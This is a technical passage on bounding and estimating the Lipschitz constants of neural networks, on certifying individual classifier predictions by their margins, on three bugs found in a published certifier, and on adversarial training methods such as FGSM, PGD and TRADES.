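LipSDP's matrix covers every neuron in the network. For n hidden layers of m neurons each, the amount of computation grows as n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) proves that the large matrix condition holds exactly when a chain of small conditions holds, one for each layer. Its method works from input to output, solving a small semidefinite program at each layer that involves only that layer's weights and the next layer's. It then passes on a matrix that summarises the layers so far. Although the split is exact, the method loses some accuracy because it fixes the early multipliers before it reaches the later layers. The computation grows as nm⁴ for n layers of width m, so doubling the depth doubles the work.

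A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, without a solver. Its running time grows as nm³. On the |x| network it gives √2 (about 1.41), which lies between the product bound of 2 and the exact value of 1 from LipSDP. Both versions of ECLipsE give upper bounds.

In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, the two valid versions of LipSDP failed at 30 and 50 layers, while ECLipsE's running time grew linearly with depth. But on 50-layer networks, ECLipsE could not finish within 30 minutes once the layers reached 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds with layers of 1,000.

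These sizes are small for image classification. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest writing a convolutional layer as one large matrix, but a layer with 65,536 outputs is 65 times as wide as the widest layer they tested. If the time kept growing with the cube of the width, ECLipsE-Fast would need about 50 days for a 50-layer network with layers that wide.

Other researchers rewrite LipSDP as an eigenvalue optimization problem. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one such version, EP-LipSDP, whose optimal bound equals LipSDP's, but the solver still has to get near that optimum. When Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, another eigenvalue method, on 50-layer networks, it returned values 10,000 to a million times larger than the plain product bound. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler instead wrapped an exponential-time search around the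 semidefinite program to make its bound somewhat tighter.

### Local bounds and exact methods

A bound for a small neighbourhood of one input can be far tighter than a global one, because any ReLU that stays on or off throughout the neighbourhood acts as an affine map.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build this into the layer-by-layer method. At each layer, they bound how fast every neuron's input can change as the network's input moves. Multiplying that rate by the input radius gives a range for the neuron's input, which limits the possible slopes of its activation function. They use these narrower limits to choose the layer's multipliers, then go to the next layer. The result is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

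They tested the method on a 30-layer network with five inputs and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. At the centre of the neighbourhood, the network's sensitivity to very small changes was 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the local constant. As the neighbourhood's radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the upper bounds from the more accurate versions of the method fell almost to 0.0015, so the two bounds nearly determined the local constant at the smallest radius.

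Because solvers work with finite precision, they sometimes return multipliers that violate the matrix condition, and the resulting number isn't a valid bound. The 2025 method checks the condition at every layer and uses a formula instead when the check fails.

Exact methods for ReLU networks search over which ReLUs are on or off. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) wrote this search as a mixed-integer program, with binary variables recording whether each ReLU is on. Branch-and-bound methods such as LipBaB (2021) start with an upper bound that covers all on-off patterns, then split the problem by fixing one ReLU on or off. They discard any branch whose upper bound is below a value already reached in another branch. The search gives the exact Lipschitz constant if it finishes, and if it stops early, the largest upper bound among the remaining branches is still a valid upper bound on the constant.

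The worst-case time is exponential in the number of ReLUs, so these methods are limited to small networks or small neighbourhoods, where few activation patterns remain. Kuang and colleagues note that local constants can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time if the radius is small enough.

### Estimates from samples

Sampling needs no access to the weights if it compares pairs of inputs. For any two distinct inputs, the change in output divided by the change in input is at most L, so the largest ratio found is a lower bound on L. With access to the network's derivatives, one can sample single points instead. Luo and colleagues state that, for a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain, L is the least upper bound of the gradient's length. The gradient's length at any point is therefore also a lower bound on L.

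One can also change the input step by step to increase the gradient's length, rather than sample inputs at random. Luo and colleagues used this method to check the constants they derived for common activation functions. They derived ½ for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and ¼ for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Earlier papers had used 1 for both, so any product bound that relied on those figures was larger than necessary.

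CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, is designed to correct for a sample probably missing the steepest point. It draws many batches of random points around one input, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the fitted limit can be above or below the true maximum.

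This approach can miss a narrow steep region. For example, two ReLUs can produce a function that is flat except for a slope of 1,000 between 0 and 0.0001. A thousand random points between −1 and 1 have about a 5% chance of including one on the slope. If none lands there, every sampled gradient is zero, and fitting a curve to those zeros cannot recover the value 1,000. Computing slopes between pairs of points works somewhat better here. If neighboring points are 0.002 apart, some pair straddles the rise and gives a slope of about 50, which is a twentieth of the true maximum.

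### The discrete modulus of continuity

*Beyond Lipschitz*, published in May 2026, applies the idea of comparing pairs to the whole curve ω(r). For N sampled inputs x₁, …, x_N, Dölz and colleagues define the discrete modulus of continuity as

ω_N(r) = max { ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖ : ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ r }.

ω_N(r) is the largest output change between any two samples within r of each other. It can't exceed the true ω(r), which covers all such pairs of inputs, not just the sampled ones. The largest value of ω_N(r)/r is the steepest slope between any two samples, so it is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L.

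The algorithm starts with a list of K radii, each with a running maximum of zero. For every pair of the N samples, it computes the input distance and the output distance. At each radius greater than or equal to the input distance, it raises the maximum to the output distance if that is larger. An efficient version takes time proportional to N² + K. For large collections, a batched version shuffles the data, divides it into batches of C samples and compares pairs only within a batch, which reduces the time to about N × C.

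Comparing images only within batches misses some pairs, which can lower the estimate but not raise it. On handwritten digits, the steepest slope was 0.179 with batches of 10 and 0.242 with all 70,000 images together. For AlexNet on about 1.5 million ImageNet pictures, batches of 1,000 took 442 minutes and gave a steepest slope of 0.0106. The product bound for a separately trained AlexNet is about 793,000, so the two figures leave L almost undetermined. Ordinary photographs lie far apart, and the slope between two distant images can be small even when the network has steep regions between them, which adversarial examples exploit.

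The convergence theorem states how densely the samples must cover the input domain. If every point of the domain lies within h/2 of a sample, then for any r ≥ h,

0 ≤ ω(r) − ω_N(r) ≤ 3ω(h).

The error therefore goes to zero as the gaps shrink to zero. But its size depends on ω(h), which is part of what we are trying to measure, and the covering condition is impractical for images. With h = 0.5, covering the 3,072-dimensional box of CIFAR-10 inputs would take at least 2³⁰⁷² samples, about 10⁹²⁵, even under the more lenient maximum norm.

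The theory is even weaker for L itself. The paper's general error bound, applied to the steepest slope, includes the term 4ω(h)/q, where q is the smallest distance between two samples. Samples that cover a connected domain this closely must include two that are at most h apart, so the term is at least 4ω(h)/h, which tends to 4L as h shrinks. The error can never exceed L, so the bound is uninformative. The steepest sampled slope still converges to L as the gaps between samples shrink, but the theorem gives no rate.

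### A lower bound above an upper bound

Dölz and colleagues compared their estimate with the product bound and ECLipsE on networks trained to predict house prices in California. They first tried a single affine layer, where the exact constant is easy to compute. The steepest sampled slope was 1.11 and the exact value 1.12. For ReLU networks they report:

| Layers × neurons per layer | Product bound | ECLipsE | Steepest sampled slope |
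|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 × 100 | 372 | 4.41 | 5.17 |
| 3 × 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 × 50 | 1,530 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5 × 100 | 9,090 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| 5 × 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20 × 50 | 1.04 × 10¹² | 0.0569 | 1.26 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 × 100 | 1.06 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0546 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 × 200 | 1.00 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0583 | 6.61 × 10⁻⁸ |

The product bound is useless for the 20-layer networks, which had failed to learn and returned nearly the same price for every house. It is more troubling that the sampled slope is larger than ECLipsE's figure for the three 3-layer networks and the widest 5-layer one. L can't be both at least 5.22 and at most 4.10, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

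Dölz and colleagues write that ECLipsE underestimates L in these four cases, and add that it relied on ECLipsE-Fast for all the networks. That can't fully explain the underestimates, because ECLipsE-Fast is also a proven upper bound, though looser than ECLipsE, so using it should make the figure too high. A failed solver can't explain them either if the program really used ECLipsE-Fast, which has no solver.

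Alternatively, the two programs may have received different versions of the network, for instance with inputs or outputs on different scales. Rounding could also inflate a sampled slope if two houses have almost identical data, because the calculation then divides by a tiny distance. Evaluating the network in higher precision on the pair of houses that gave 5.22 would help narrow this down. If the slope stays the same, then 4.10 is not a bound for that network, and a guaranteed radius based on it would be 27% larger than one based on 5.22.

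### Choosing an estimate

Sampled slopes and gradients are usually enough to diagnose a network. They are quick to compute and work on any architecture. A high value proves that the network has a steep region, but a low value is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the samples are ordinary images. A search that moves towards inputs with larger gradients is a harder test than random sampling. The curve ω_N(r) also shows the distances at which the outputs start to change, which a single constant can't show.

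An estimate used during training needs to be quick to recompute after every update and have a usable gradient. The product of the layers' norms, computed by power iteration, meets both requirements. Because the weights change little between updates, each round can start from the previous vector v, and one or two steps are often enough. The result is a slight underestimate, which does little harm unless the estimate is used as a guarantee.

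A guarantee requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which rules out CLEVER, sampled slopes and power iteration stopped early, since all three can underestimate it. Gram iteration followed by the product rule is the simplest valid method and works on large convolutional networks, though the bound may be too loose to certify anything unless training has kept it small. For fully connected networks with up to a few hundred neurons per layer, ECLipsE gives a tighter bound, and its local successor gives a still tighter one around a particular input. A sampling search is a useful check on any of these bounds, because a single pair of inputs with a slope steeper than the bound refutes it.

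## Guaranteeing a single prediction, and checking the guarantee

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant and the margin of a prediction together give a certified radius within which no input change can alter the predicted class. Calculating this radius takes one run of the network and one division. The guarantee holds only if the bound is valid and the program that applies it has no errors. In 2025, researchers found that a published program had certified thousands of predictions that an attack could change.

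### From margin to radius

Distances are Euclidean unless otherwise stated. Let y be the predicted class at input x, j any other class, and m the margin. Suppose that changing the input by δ changes the score of y by a and the score of j by b.

1. By the definition of L, the full list of score changes has length at most L‖δ‖. Leaving out the other classes can only shorten the list, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖.
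2. The gap between y and j changes by a − b, so it shrinks by at most |a| + |b|.
3. Since (|a| + |b|)² = 2(a² + b²) − (|a| − |b|)², the sum |a| + |b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²).
4. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. It started at m or more, so it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

This holds for every rival class j, so y keeps the highest score throughout that radius. If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" scores 5.0 and L is 5, the certified radius is 2.1/(√2 × 5), or about 0.30. A cruder argument would let each score change by the full L‖δ‖, which replaces √2 with 2 and gives a radius of only 0.21. The two changes cannot both be that large, because L‖δ‖ limits their combined Euclidean norm.

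*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the version that uses √2 and a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the network than L and m. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, point out that some functions reach the limit exactly. Here is one with a single input t, where L is 5 and the scores at t = 0 are the same as before:

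cat = 7.1 − 5t/√2, dog = 5.0 + 5t/√2.

The two scores are equal at t = 0.297, the certified radius before rounding, so the guarantee needs a strict inequality. Brau and colleagues state the theorem with "at most", which includes the tie.

### Other norms

The same proof works for the whole family of p-norms, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 2 is the Euclidean norm and the limit as p grows is the maximum norm. Luo and colleagues give the general radius as

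m / (2^(1−1/p) · L),

with L measured in the p-norm for both the input and the scores. The factor in front of L is √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the maximum norm, where one score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount. For p = 1, which adds up the absolute changes, the factor is 1. The value of L also depends on the norm, so a smaller factor does not necessarily mean a larger radius.

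### A separate bound for each pair of classes

A single L covers the worst change in all the scores together, but a prediction changes only when one particular rival overtakes the winner. A tighter certificate bounds how fast each gap can change. If L_yj is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f_y − f_j, the certified radius is the smallest value of

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_yj

over all the rivals j. The exact constant of f_y − f_j is never more than √2 · L, so this method does at least as well as the single-constant formula if the bounds are equally good.

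Tsuzuku and colleagues compute L_yj from the last layer's weights. Each class j has a row of weights w_j in that layer, so the gap between y and j depends on the difference w_y − w_j. If the earlier layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, then K‖w_y − w_j‖ is a valid L_yj.

Suppose K = 1 and the last layer has two inputs and three classes, with weights (3, 1) for cat, (3, 0) for dog and (−1, 4) for truck. The cat and dog rows differ by (0, 1), which has length 1, while the cat and truck rows differ by (4, −3), which has length 5. If the scores are 7.1, 5.0 and 3.1, dog cannot overtake cat within a distance of 2.1/1 = 2.1, and truck cannot do so within 4.0/5 = 0.8. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 0.8. The single-constant formula gives only 0.34, because it uses the spectral norm of the whole layer, which is 4.41.

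Truck sets the radius in this example even though dog has the second-highest score. A program that checked only the runner-up would report 2.1, which is not a valid guarantee.

The bounds can also be local. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the rate of change of each gap only inside a ball of radius R around x. The bound doesn't apply outside the ball, so the guaranteed radius can't exceed R, and they look for the R that makes it largest. For the steep score in the earlier two-point example, the global constant guarantees a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0. With R = 0.4, the score is flat across the ball, so the guaranteed radius rises to 0.4.

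For a linear classifier, the method gives the exact distance to the nearest class change. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. But they worked out the neural-network version only for a single hidden layer, because computation grows rapidly with depth.

### Margins and constants have to be read together

The certificate formula explains the contrast between the two networks that Brau and colleagues plotted. A change of about 0.07 reduces the ordinary ResNet-56's margin from 10.2 to zero, so its L must be at least 10.2/(1.414 × 0.07), or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

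A small L proves nothing alone either, because rescaling the scores changes the margin by the same factor. Halving every score leaves the certificate unchanged:

(m/2) / (√2 · L/2) = m / (√2 · L).

Dividing the ResNet's scores by its Lipschitz constant would make it 1-Lipschitz too. The same change of 0.07 would still change its prediction, and its margin would be at most 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the other network.

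### What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated r. Computing it requires the correct labels, which the certificate does not use. A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a cat image that the network confidently classifies as a dog can have a large certified radius.

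Results from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show how common such mistakes can be. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Images | Radius r | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
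|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 10.17% |

On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) avoids certifying wrong predictions by setting the margin of a misclassified input to zero, but this requires the correct label, which someone using a deployed network doesn't know.

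True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no change within r alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on this share, because a valid certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction may lack a certificate if the bound on L is loose. Attacks give an upper limit by showing that some predictions are unstable, though they may miss others because the search was poor.

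Running attacks and computing certificates therefore gives an upper and a lower bound on the share of test predictions that are stable. On the MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, several attacks left 97.46% of predictions unchanged and certificates covered 95.74%, so the true share lies within a range of 1.72 percentage points.

For networks trained in the ordinary way, the bracket can be too wide to be useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 28 × 28 images without controlling its Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012 and the median size of a successful attack was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They estimated how much each step of the argument contributed to the difference:

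- the computed upper bound was about 39.9 times the true global constant;
- using the global constant instead of the local one cost a further factor of 1.13;
- the radius from the local constant fell short of the attack's distance by a factor of 1.82.

The true constants in this comparison were estimated from the largest gradients found, so the first factor may be overstated. Even so, most of the looseness seems to come from the bound on L and little from the margin argument. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to make its certificates larger, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. Its median certified radius was 1.02, slightly larger than the changes that typically fooled the ordinary network.

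### Three errors in a published certifier

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released a program with their 2021 paper on networks that can abstain. The program computes a bound for each pair of classes and uses these bounds to certify predictions. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make it certify unstable predictions.

The first error produced a Lipschitz constant that was too small. The program used power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 in every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. This makes no practical difference with ordinary weights, but in a layer with tiny weights the vector's length can be less than 10⁻⁹. Dividing by the larger number then leaves the vector much too short and makes the estimate too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program returned about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 6% too small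 and makes every certified radius 6% too large.

The error can be far greater than that. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This changes neither the predictions nor the true Lipschitz constant, but it eventually made the program's estimate extremely small. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images in the 10,000-image test set, so true robust accuracy was at most 13.18%.

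Someone could exploit this by publishing a network with rescaled weights and advertising it as robust. A buyer who ran the genuine certifier on it would get a figure that supported the claim.

The second error involved tied scores. To decide whether to abstain, the program compares the winning score with each rival's score plus an allowance for how much that rival could gain within r. It should have removed only the winner from the list of rivals, but it removed every class whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the program certified the prediction at every radius. The correct radius for a tie is zero, because an arbitrarily small change can break the tie.

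Ties are rare among ordinary images, but an attacker who knows the weights can create one by searching for an input that makes all the scores zero. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The third error came from rounding. Computers usually store network weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and a smallest positive value. In a two-weight network with weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, the program rounded the Lipschitz bounds to zero and certified every prediction at every radius. But the network changes its prediction at an input of zero, so a very small change to an input near zero can change the prediction.

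### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The first two errors were in the code and the mathematics behind it was sound, so a proof on paper that the margin certificate is valid does not rule them out. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets a written specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies a prediction at radius r, every input within r of the original input receives the same class.

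The program first computes a bound for each pair of classes, once per network. It uses Gram iteration, which approaches each layer's norm from above, and calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts them to 16 decimal places after each round, then adds an upper limit on the resulting error. It computes square roots by a method that never returns too small a value. To certify a prediction, it checks that the gap to every rival class is strictly greater than r times the bound for that pair.

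This caution lowers certified accuracy only slightly, by 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points compared with the original program on the three networks in the table. Computing the bounds took about 17 minutes for MNIST, 20 minutes for Fashion-MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, whose images are larger. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues consider the original program good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for networks in safety-critical use.

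The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. This is a serious limitation for CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy was 57.7%, about 30 points below that of the most advanced networks of this type. The proof also assumes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The proof also doesn't cover rounding inside the network. The specification describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can shift its scores slightly. This matters most when the gap between scores only just exceeds the required amount.

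Similar concerns apply to certifiers that do not use Lipschitz constants. One widely used family computes the range of values that each neuron can take as the input varies, and its developers usually prove by hand that the rules for computing these ranges never leave out a possible value. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks such rules automatically for networks of any architecture. ProveSound covers many more kinds of network than the Dafny program, but it checks only the mathematical rules, so it would not catch a coding mistake like the one that removed tied classes.

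### Attacking inside the certified radius

One can test a certifier by attacking inputs it has certified. For each input, the attack searches within slightly less than the certified radius for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. If the certificate is valid, no such perturbation exists, so a single success proves there is an error in the Lipschitz constant, the comparison of scores or the arithmetic. Rerunning the network on the perturbed input in higher precision helps show whether rounding is responsible.

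This test detects large errors more easily than small ones. If the smallest successful attack is 80 times the certified radius, as it typically was for Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary network, the program could overstate the radius 50-fold and an attack within the overstated radius would still usually fail. Networks with tight certificates make better test cases. A linear classifier is especially useful because the pairwise certificate gives the exact distance to a class change, so an attack at 99% of the radius should always fail and one at 101% should succeed unless limits on pixel values prevent it.

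Attacks on ordinary test images would probably have missed the error with tied scores, since such images almost never produce an exact tie. A tester has to construct a tie and confirm that the program does not certify the prediction. Another test, which needs no attack, is to halve one layer's weights and biases and double the next layer's weights. This should not change a radius computed from the layer norms, so if the radius grows, the program has a fault.

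## Adversarial training as a way to enlarge the input radius

Adversarial training is meant to increase the distance an input can move before the network's prediction changes, which certificates and attacks only measure. At each training step, an attack alters the training images within a chosen radius r to make the network do as badly as possible, and the network then learns from the altered images.

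### The objective and the attacks

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy,

ℓ(x, y) = −ln p_y(x),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.16 at 85% and 0.80 at 45%. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss over the training set. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within r:

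min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ, y) ].

This is the *min-max objective*. An attack approximates the inner maximum, and the usual weight updates handle the outer minimum.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of the input increases. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates, so it moves every entry by the full r in the direction that raises the loss.

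Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues brought to adversarial training in 2017, takes several smaller steps:

1. Start from a random δ within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ.
4. Clip every entry of δ to between −r and r. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train on x + δ.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues use ten steps with α = 2/255 and r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Without the clipping, ten steps could change a pixel value by 20/255. They estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

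### What happens to the radius

For an input x and a tolerance τ, let r(x, τ) be the largest r such that

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The modulus of continuity ω(r) gives the largest output change for a chosen input radius r. Here we instead fix the output tolerance τ, and r(x, τ) gives the radius at a single input x. The global requirement ω(r) ≤ τ holds exactly when r(x, τ) ≥ r at every x. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, then r(x, τ) ≥ τ/L at every x.

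In these terms, adversarial training is meant to increase r(x, τ) at the training inputs. Casadio and colleagues likewise interpret it as training for the tolerance requirement. This interpretation is only roughly right, because the standard loss compares the network's output at the perturbed input with the label, not with its output at x.

The ambiguous handwritten seven from earlier shows the difference. The network gives it a 51% probability of being a 7, for a loss of 0.67. A small input change that raises the probability to 91% lowers the loss to 0.09, so an attack that maximizes loss doesn't select it, and training does nothing to prevent it. A change that lowers the probability to 49% raises the loss to 0.71. The attack selects this change instead, even though it moves the output by only two percentage points.

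If the loss stays at or below ℓ throughout the ball, the correct class keeps a probability of at least e^(−ℓ), so no class's probability can move by more than 1 − e^(−ℓ). A worst-case loss of 0.05 therefore limits the movement to about 5 percentage points. Losses on CIFAR-10 are usually much larger. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks typically give 60–70% probability to the class of a correctly classified test image. For such images, the bound allows shifts of 30 points or more.

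TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises the output change directly. It minimises the average of

ℓ(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. If the ambiguous digit has only two plausible classes, the jump from 51% to 91% has a divergence of 0.535 and the slip to 49% has one of 0.0008. TRADES therefore penalises the large shift and almost ignores the small one.

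If the penalized divergence never exceeds κ within the ball, then by Pinsker's inequality no class's probability can change by more than √(κ/2), which serves as the output tolerance. For example, a maximum divergence of 0.005 keeps every probability within 5 percentage points of its value at the center of the ball.

Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write these methods as one family:

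ℓ(x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of [ ℓ(x + δ, y) − ℓ(x, y) ].

Setting λ = 1 cancels the clean loss and leaves the min-max objective. Setting λ = ½ averages the clean and attacked losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when training with FGSM. Replacing the bracketed term with the divergence gives TRADES.

### The link to gradients

For a small enough δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

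ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g = ∇ₓℓ(x, y).

Finding the worst δ then has an exact solution. Under the maximum norm, each term gᵢδᵢ can be at most r|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ = r · sign(gᵢ). This is the FGSM step, and it raises the loss by r(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to r‖g‖₂, which the attack reaches by moving a distance r straight along g. In both cases

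worst loss within r ≈ ℓ(x, y) + r · ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the *dual norm* of the one that limits the attack. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values.

For a linear score the approximation is exact. Take s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and r = 0.1, with an attacker who wants to lower the score:

- A Euclidean attack moves the input by (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. This is r times √(3² + 4²) = 5.
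- A maximum-norm attack moves the input by (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is r times 3 + 4 = 7.

For a tolerance of 0.5, r(x, τ) is therefore 0.5/5 = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm and 0.5/7, or about 0.071, in the maximum norm. The only way to enlarge either radius is to make the weights smaller in the dual norm. The difference between the norms grows with the number of inputs. If all 3,072 weights of a linear score on CIFAR-10 images had the same size, a maximum-norm attack would lower the score 55.4 times as much as a Euclidean attack of the same radius.

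To first order, adversarial training penalises the size of the loss gradient at each training input. One can also add that penalty explicitly, as the next section describes.

An exact inequality uses the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball instead of the gradient at x. Wu and colleagues use it to bound the rise in loss by r times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound can be much larger than the estimate from the gradient at x, because the loss can be flat at x and steep nearby. FGSM uses only the gradient at x, so it can miss the steep part.

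### Adversarial training as a local penalty on the operator norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a similar link for the whole list of scores. Let J be the Jacobian of the network at x, the matrix that lists the slope of every score with respect to every input entry. In a ReLU network, the scores change by exactly Jδ as long as no ReLU switches on or off between x and x + δ. The largest possible change within r is then r times the operator norm of J,

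‖J‖ = max { ‖Jv‖ : ‖v‖ = 1 },

which for Euclidean distances is the spectral norm of J. So r(x, τ) = τ/‖J‖, provided that this radius still lies in the region where no ReLU switches. Halving the norm doubles the radius.

The theorem states that adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on ‖J‖ at each training input when three conditions hold:

- No ReLU switches anywhere within r of the input.
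- The attack maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the change in the scores, and not the loss against the label.
- The attack's step size α goes to infinity.

With an infinite step size, the latest gradient completely outweighs the previous position, so only the new direction remains after the projection. Each step then multiplies a vector by J and by its transpose. This is power iteration, the method described earlier for a single layer's spectral norm, applied to the whole network at one image. FGSM corresponds to a single round, which usually isn't enough to find the direction of greatest sensitivity. Roth and colleagues say this is why training with single-step gradient attacks protects poorly against attacks with many steps.

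Standard adversarial training doesn't meet the condition on the loss, because cross-entropy directs the attack towards lowering the correct class's score relative to the others, and the scores may move further in some other direction. It usually doesn't meet the condition on the ReLUs either, but this matters less. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stay nearly linear out to about the training radius even though some ReLUs switch, so the equivalence still holds approximately.

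The experiments testing the theory used CIFAR-10 and mainly a 7-layer convolutional network. They compared adversarial training with two explicit penalties, one on the norm of the Jacobian at the training images and one on the spectral norms of the separate layers. Both penalties were tuned so that all three networks had the same accuracy on unaltered images. At 200 test images, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian (computed up to the last hidden layer), and the two networks were equally accurate under attack. The layer-by-layer penalty had almost no effect on the singular values or on accuracy under attack.

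### Measured radii before and after training

Smaller singular values suggest a larger radius, but Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured the radius itself in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They define an image's critical radius as the largest maximum-norm change within which the prediction provably stays correct. This corresponds to the unchanged-class requirement, because the limit is set by a change of class rather than by the output moving by τ.

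One experiment began with 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected networks for handwritten digits. The two architectures with the lowest and highest median critical radius were then retrained with FGSM at a radius of 0.2 and with PGD at 0.3. For each of the first 100 test images that a network classified correctly, a binary search was run over radii from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart. At each radius tested, a complete verifier had up to an hour to prove the prediction safe or find an adversarial example.

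| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 neurons | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 |
| 512 neurons | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 |
| 512 neurons | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 |
| About 3,000 neurons | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 |
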